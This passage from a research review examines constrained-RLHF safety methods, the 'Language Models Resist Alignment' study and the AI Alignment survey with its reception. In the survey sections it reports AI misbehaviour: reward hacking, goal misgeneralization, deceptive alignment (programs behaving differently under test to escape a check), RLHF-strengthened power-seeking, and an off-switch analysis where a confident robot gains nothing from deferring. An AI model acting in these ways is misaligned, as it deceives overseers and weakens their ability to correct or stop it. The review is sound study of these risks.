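Several later methods still limit the average cost but change how training enforces the limit. An average from a sample is only an estimate, so Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train under a deliberately pessimistic limit and then test the model on prompts held back from training. If the upper confidence bound on the model's average cost is too high, the algorithm returns no model. In one trial at each of five limits, Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the new method met all five.

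The model with ten harmful answers in 100 would still meet this guarantee. With 4,000 test prompts and 90% confidence, the upper bound on its average cost would be about −4.3, below a limit of −3. The researchers also dropped the label terms from the cost model's loss. Without them, zero no longer marks the border between safe and unsafe, which makes the guarantee's coverage less clear.

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) replace the moving λ with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. They accept that this does not control individual answers, and argue that a worst-case rule would make training brittle. In human comparisons with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, their model won 54.4% on helpfulness and 59.5% on harmlessness, with ties counted as half a win.

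They also criticise the original cost model for reacting to alarming words. For example, it gave an unsafe score to a reply that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and advised against it. The cost model marked only 94 of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF model as safe, though human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were. In a test by Peng and colleagues with different prompts, the group's cost model marked 90.58% of answers as safe. The gap is so large that the two teams may also have applied the cost model differently.

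Pandit and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to keywords to the ranking term. They argue that because five answers yield ten pairs but only five safety labels, the rankings can overwhelm the labels and push a safe answer's score above zero. However, the loss that Dai and colleagues published counts both answers' labels again for every pair, so five answers produce ten ranking terms and twenty label terms. This ratio is the same for any number of answers, so the argument does not explain the sensitivity to keywords, though the sensitivity may be real.

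*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the averaging problem more directly by looking at the whole spread of costs. The researchers sort the costs of the new model's answers from lowest to highest, do the same for the starting model, and compare the two lists position by position. The new model must improve on the starting model by a set total. The basic rule adds up the improvements and ignores positions where the new model is worse, so gains on mild answers can still make up for very harmful ones. The researchers therefore allow extra weight on the highest costs. If all the weight is on the worst tenth, a model whose worst ten answers in 100 are as harmful as before gets no credit for improving the other 90. They report better harmlessness than Safe RLHF, including on unfamiliar prompts, and competitive helpfulness.

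Chittepu and colleagues' inference-time method applies the trade-off without retraining the model. It estimates λ from a small set of prompts, has the model write several answers to each question, and picks the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. The method is much easier to adjust when safety requirements change, but the limit still applies to the average cost. In their tests on Llama-3.2-3B, though, Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of the methods they compared.

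The Peking University group's extension, *Safe RLHF-V*, covers models that take images as well as text. The researchers found that the ordinary λ updates could make such a model collapse, so they put a ceiling on λ. In training, λ rose quickly to the ceiling, stayed there while the model became safer, then fell to zero. They report gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness, with GPT-4o as the judge. Fixed weights worked well only when chosen carefully, while updating λ gave win rates of about 70% from a range of starting values. That strengthens the case for updating λ, but the safety limit again applies to the average across responses.

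### Whether the safety lasts

All the methods that retrain the model also depend on later users not undoing the training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, argues that such training is easy to reverse. It describes language models as "elastic", meaning that further fine-tuning tends to pull a model back towards the behaviour it learned from its original training text, and a small amount of data can be enough.

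They explain this by the relative sizes of the datasets. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, so they use compression to measure how closely the model still fits each dataset. They derive that the fit to each dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to the dataset's size when the model is trained on a little new data. If the original text is a thousand times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens roughly a thousand times as fast as the fit to the original text. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more under the same pull.

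The derivation assumes the model learned all the datasets together, whereas real training uses them in sequence, so the thousandfold figure does not predict the result for any particular model. But the experiments show the same general pattern. Under further fine-tuning, performance fell quickly at first, then much more slowly as the model approached its original behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those trained on more text. Safe RLHF's limit applies only during its own training, so anyone who later fine-tunes a Beaver model without the cost model and λ is training without that limit.

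## The alignment survey, and the group's reception in China and abroad

BeaverTails and Safe RLHF address one kind of failure, chatbots giving harmful answers to single questions. The survey that Ji, Qiu and colleagues posted in October 2023 covers the whole field of alignment, including the possibility that an advanced AI system will deceive its supervisors or escape their control.

*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* argues that AI systems have a growing effect on society and bring serious risks, and that misaligned systems, which do things people did not intend, are a significant source of those risks. It also argues that research and practice can make systems less misaligned.

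The middle step needs the most defence, because AI can do great harm without being misaligned. A model that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon has done what its user wanted. Ji, Qiu and colleagues accept this, and put malicious use outside alignment, along with the commercial competition that tempts developers to neglect safety. That boundary fits poorly with the group's own work. Alpaca also did what the user wanted when it produced a plan for stealing from a grocery store, yet BeaverTails exists to train models not to give such answers. The survey still covers these cases, because it requires aligned systems to respect moral values as well as intentions.

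### Two ways for training to fail

Ji, Qiu and colleagues trace most misalignment to reward hacking or goal misgeneralization. In reward hacking, the score used in training is a poor stand-in for what people want, and the system exploits the difference. Their example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which a program learned to collect bonus items instead of racing.

Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the score is sound, because the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same score during training. In the game CoinRun, a program learned to reach a coin at the end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the program often ran to the end anyway, still playing well but pursuing the wrong goal.

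Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization are hard to tell apart in a chatbot. Suppose a model gives a detailed, harmful answer. If annotators had rewarded such answers for being helpful, this is reward hacking. If they had marked them down, it looks like goal misgeneralization. Ji, Qiu and colleagues concede that the line can be vague, but it matters in practice because better annotation should help with reward hacking, while a misgeneralized goal can persist even with flawless annotation.

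The survey also takes seriously the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a misaligned system misleads its supervisors into believing it is doing what they want. The evidence in 2023 was thin. In one experiment, evolving computer programs came to reproduce more slowly when they were being tested, and so escaped a check on their reproduction rate. Natural selection can produce that without any intention to deceive. Another finding was more directly relevant to chatbots: language models often suggested power-seeking behaviour in response to test prompts, and RLHF strengthened the tendency. Ji, Qiu and colleagues call some of the capabilities they discuss speculative, but they argue that researchers should examine them before it is too late, and they include existential risk among the possible outcomes.

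### RICE: four objectives

The survey sets out four objectives for an aligned system, abbreviated as RICE: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality.

Robustness means the system keeps behaving properly in unfamiliar conditions and under attack. Beaver-v1 fell short of this when it wrote a program that judged officials by race, although it gave no harmful answer when asked directly.

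Interpretability means people can understand the reasoning inside the system. A model may refuse to discuss a bomb because it detected a dangerous request, or only because the word "bomb" appears. The refusal looks the same either way, so researchers have to examine the model's internal workings to tell which reason applies.

Controllability means that people can direct the system, correct it and stop it. One of the models covered in the survey, the off-switch game, shows when a machine would have reason to allow this. Suppose a robot is considering an action that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner stops only the bad action, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot does best by deferring. But if it is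 certain that the action is worth 10, it gains nothing from letting the owner intervene. The result therefore depends on the robot being uncertain about what its owner wants, and on the owner choosing well.

Ethicality means the system respects human norms and values. The program that judged officials by race would violate this objective even if it ran flawlessly and its user could stop it at any time.

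It is harder to decide whose values should count. Ji, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that values differ greatly between cultures, and cite surveys in 20 countries that identified ten widely recognised values. They also discuss using social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, to represent a population fairly. BeaverTails used no such method and applied the researchers' own standard.

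RICE is broader than "helpful, honest, harmless", the standard that researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2021, which mostly describes good answers. A model could meet that standard on every test question and still fail under attack or resist correction, so Ji, Qiu and colleagues included robustness and controllability. Safe RLHF trains directly for helpfulness and harmlessness, so even complete success would leave much of RICE unaddressed. RICE also does not rank its objectives, although they can conflict, since a fully controllable system will carry out an unethical order.

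### The alignment cycle

The survey divides alignment into two parts that form a cycle. Forward alignment trains a system to meet a set of requirements. Backward alignment checks whether the system meets them, governs its use, and revises the requirements for the next round of training.

Forward alignment starts with learning from feedback, which includes RLHF. Its main unsolved problem is scalable oversight, or how people can judge the work of systems that know more than they do. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, who may find it easier to spot a flaw in an argument than to solve the problem alone. Another is recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI assistants trained on easier tasks to help them evaluate harder ones.

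The rest of forward alignment concerns learning under distribution shift, a change in the kind of input a system receives. Engineers can prepare for this by adding hostile or unusual inputs to the training data. Sometimes the system itself causes the shift. For example, a recommendation service can change the user preferences it is supposed to serve.

Backward alignment consists of assurance and governance. Assurance gathers evidence about a system through safety tests, red-teaming and study of its internal workings. Governance covers government rules, companies' own policies, outside audits and international coordination. It also covers whether developers should release highly capable models openly, a question relevant to PKU-Alignment because the group publishes its own models and data.

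The three rounds of Safe RLHF are a small example of the cycle. Training was the forward part, and the attacks that supplied new prompts for the next round were the backward part, though the experiment did not involve governance.

Many researchers already divided the field into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the training objective captures what the designers want, and inner alignment means that the system adopts that objective. Ji, Qiu and colleagues thought this split too ambiguous, since people used the terms differently. They also cited the criticism that it creates unnecessary problems, because researchers might get a system to behave well without solving each half separately. In the survey's scheme, learning from feedback roughly corresponds to outer alignment and learning under distribution shift to inner alignment, but the new categories refer to things engineers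 do. Assurance and governance have no counterpart in the older split.

The cycle is clearer than the older terms, but it shows the stage of work at which someone might catch a failure rather than why the system fails, which the older terms emphasize. A researcher who finds a harmful answer still needs to distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralization to know what to fix.

### From preprint to journal article

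Ji, Qiu and colleagues kept revising the survey, so the current text does not reliably show what they wrote in October 2023. For example, later versions cover weak-to-strong generalization, which OpenAI introduced that December. Researchers train a stronger model on labels from a weaker one and measure how far the stronger model outperforms the weaker, as an analogy for people supervising machines more capable than themselves. The survey's four main parts, however, were already in the first version.

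A shorter Chinese version, *对齐的理论、技术与评估 (Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment)*, followed in July 2024 at a national conference on computational linguistics in Taiyuan. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024) cut the survey to 21 pages and the author list to four: Ji, Qiu, Chen Boyuan and Yang. They described it as friendly to beginners and kept RICE and the two halves of the cycle. The title and abstract mention theory, techniques and evaluation, but not governance.

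The Chinese abstract also cites the 2023 statement in which hundreds of experts and public figures called for treating extinction risk from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The group therefore presented its most alarming material to Chinese readers as well as foreign ones.

The English preprint was revised again in 2025. That October, two years after the first version, the journal *ACM Computing Surveys* published the survey as "AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey".

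### What other researchers did with the framework

Some researchers have used RICE mainly as a checklist. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) compares current language models' potential for alignment to fast, unreflective human thinking. It proposes giving AI systems internal models of cause and effect, and goes through RICE's four objectives to show what these models would add. For example, a system that could predict the effects of its actions could go beyond interpretability by explaining why it expected an action to threaten a human value.

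There is less agreement about whether all four objectives belong under "alignment". *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, credits Ji, Qiu and colleagues with wide coverage but contrasts their scheme with one from 2022 that treats robustness and monitoring as safety problems separate from alignment. A model that shares its users' values but is easy to trick would be misaligned under RICE, but aligned and insecure under the narrower definition.

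The distinction between forward and backward alignment has proved harder to maintain. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) uses both terms, but defines forward alignment as what happens during training, before release, and backward alignment as changes to a trained model during or after deployment. In the original survey, backward alignment covers the whole life of a system, including before and during training. The attacks on Beaver-v1 were therefore backward alignment by the survey's definition, but by the 2025 paper's definition the whole three-round experiment was forward alignment.

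Drawing the line at deployment makes it easier to sort cases, but it creates a new difficulty. Rodemann and colleagues define alignment as a process that changes a model's parameters θ with reference to the distance

‖f(θ) − g(ω)‖,

where ω is the target, such as observed human preferences, and f and g convert the model and the target into a form in which they can be compared. A safety test or a government rule changes no parameters by itself, yet they list both evaluations and governance under backward alignment. They also acknowledge that the separation is often less strict in practice, as when a system keeps learning after release.

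Their larger argument is against the group's training method. Rodemann and colleagues add a distinction between empirical alignment, which learns from what people do or prefer, and prescriptive alignment, which follows rules set beforehand. They oppose only the combination of forward and empirical alignment, which includes RLHF. They argue that training builds any bias in the sample of people into the model, where it is hard to separate from everything else the model has learned. Collecting more labels reduces random error but does not remove the assumptions that annotators from similar backgrounds share.

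The similar backgrounds of BeaverTails' annotators are a fair concern, but the dataset is also partly prescriptive, because the researchers wrote its harm categories and ranking rules. Written rules are easier to inspect than thousands of individual preferences, but they still reflect the views of whoever wrote them.

Malomgré and Simoens (2026) raise a different objection in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which is that the two halves do not connect. They argue that current methods tie the safety objective to the particular model in training, so developers cannot easily correct it or reuse it elsewhere. In their view, backward alignment then finds faults without repairing them. They propose learning a separate reward model from examples of expert behaviour. Automated "red teams" would search this reward model for errors, a "blue team" would direct the search towards gaps,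 and a human expert would approve each repair.

In the survey's design, backward alignment inspects a system and uses the findings to revise the requirements for the next round. The objection fits actual practice better than it fits the survey's design. Safe RLHF already had separate reward and cost models that outsiders could examine, but the team trained new ones in every round as the language model's answers changed. Malomgré and Simoens say their design would satisfy all four RICE principles. Their paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and illustrates the method in a three-dimensional toy world, so their design remains a proposal.

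### Reception in China

Chinese technology media noticed the group before its papers appeared, as the May 2023 report on the Beaver code shows. State television coverage followed. Peking University's undated web page *LLM Safety Alignment Center* states that Yang's work has featured on *Focus Interview* and *Deep International*, two programmes of the state broadcaster CCTV, but does not specify which work. The page also puts Yang's research funding at more than 30 million yuan, from national and city science bodies and from laboratories run jointly with companies.

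The centre is evidence of institutional support. It belongs to the university's innovation centre in Lin-gang, a free-trade zone in Shanghai, and builds on RICE, BeaverTails, Safe RLHF and Aligner, a later method from the group. Peking University describes this work as leading the industry in theory and having outstanding practical value. The university is promoting its own work, and its page contains at least one error. It credits Yang's team with the "helpful, honest, harmless" standard, which the survey correctly attributes to earlier work.

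The university's claims about industry are even weaker. It describes uses of the centre's language-model technology in education, health care and finance, but names no customer and gives no measured result. Most of the benefits it lists, such as personalised lessons and better diagnosis, would come from language models in general and have little to do with alignment.

Other institutions have been more prominent in national policy. In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. In *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe the association as a network of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China abroad. They identify Tsinghua University, also in Beijing, as its core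 and report that the two share an address and telephone number. The members they single out for work on testing models, which do not include Yang's group, are the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a government research academy.

The survey and the association share some intellectual history. Singer and colleagues argue that Chinese scientists helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China by taking part in the 2023 extinction statement and that year's AI safety summit in Britain. The group cited the extinction statement when it introduced alignment to Chinese students and researchers. This suggests the survey was part of a wider change in Chinese opinion, but not that it influenced policy.

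### Reception abroad

The team also announced the survey on LessWrong, an online forum where much early discussion of alignment took place. They explained that they had relied mainly on academic work but had included some forum posts, and asked readers to report omissions and mistakes. They hoped the survey would help AI researchers who did not know the field. The response was friendly but did not test the survey's framework. One reader called the survey "pretty good" and "a grab bag of things", praised its short explanations of debate and recursive reward modelling, and had not previously come across the idea of discouraging power-seeking by penalising side effects.

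Concordia AI, an independent organisation in Beijing, has done much to explain Chinese safety research to foreign readers. Two of its leaders, Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng, co-authored the survey, so Concordia is not a neutral source on it. A 2024 Carnegie Council podcast episode, *The State of AI Safety in China*, introduces Tse as Concordia's founder and chief executive and Ng as its senior programme manager. Concordia published a report with the same title in October 2023, the month the survey appeared.

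That report counted at least 13 notable Chinese laboratories with recent preprints on AI safety. It found that Chinese laboratories mostly used variants of RLHF to try to convey human goals to models, and that Chinese safety tests for language models did not focus on dangerous capabilities. Both descriptions fit the group's 2023 experiments, which tested whether a chatbot would help with theft or insult a minority, but not whether it could deceive its supervisors. The survey went well beyond these experiments in considering such risks.

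On the podcast, Ng objected to the view that China does not care about the risks of advanced AI. Singer and colleagues are more guarded, noting that the quality of safety testing by the association's members is sometimes unclear, and that the government's support may come more from wanting a place in international discussions than from deep concern about safety. These doubts about the association and its members do not easily apply to Yang's group, because outside researchers have tested the data and models it released.
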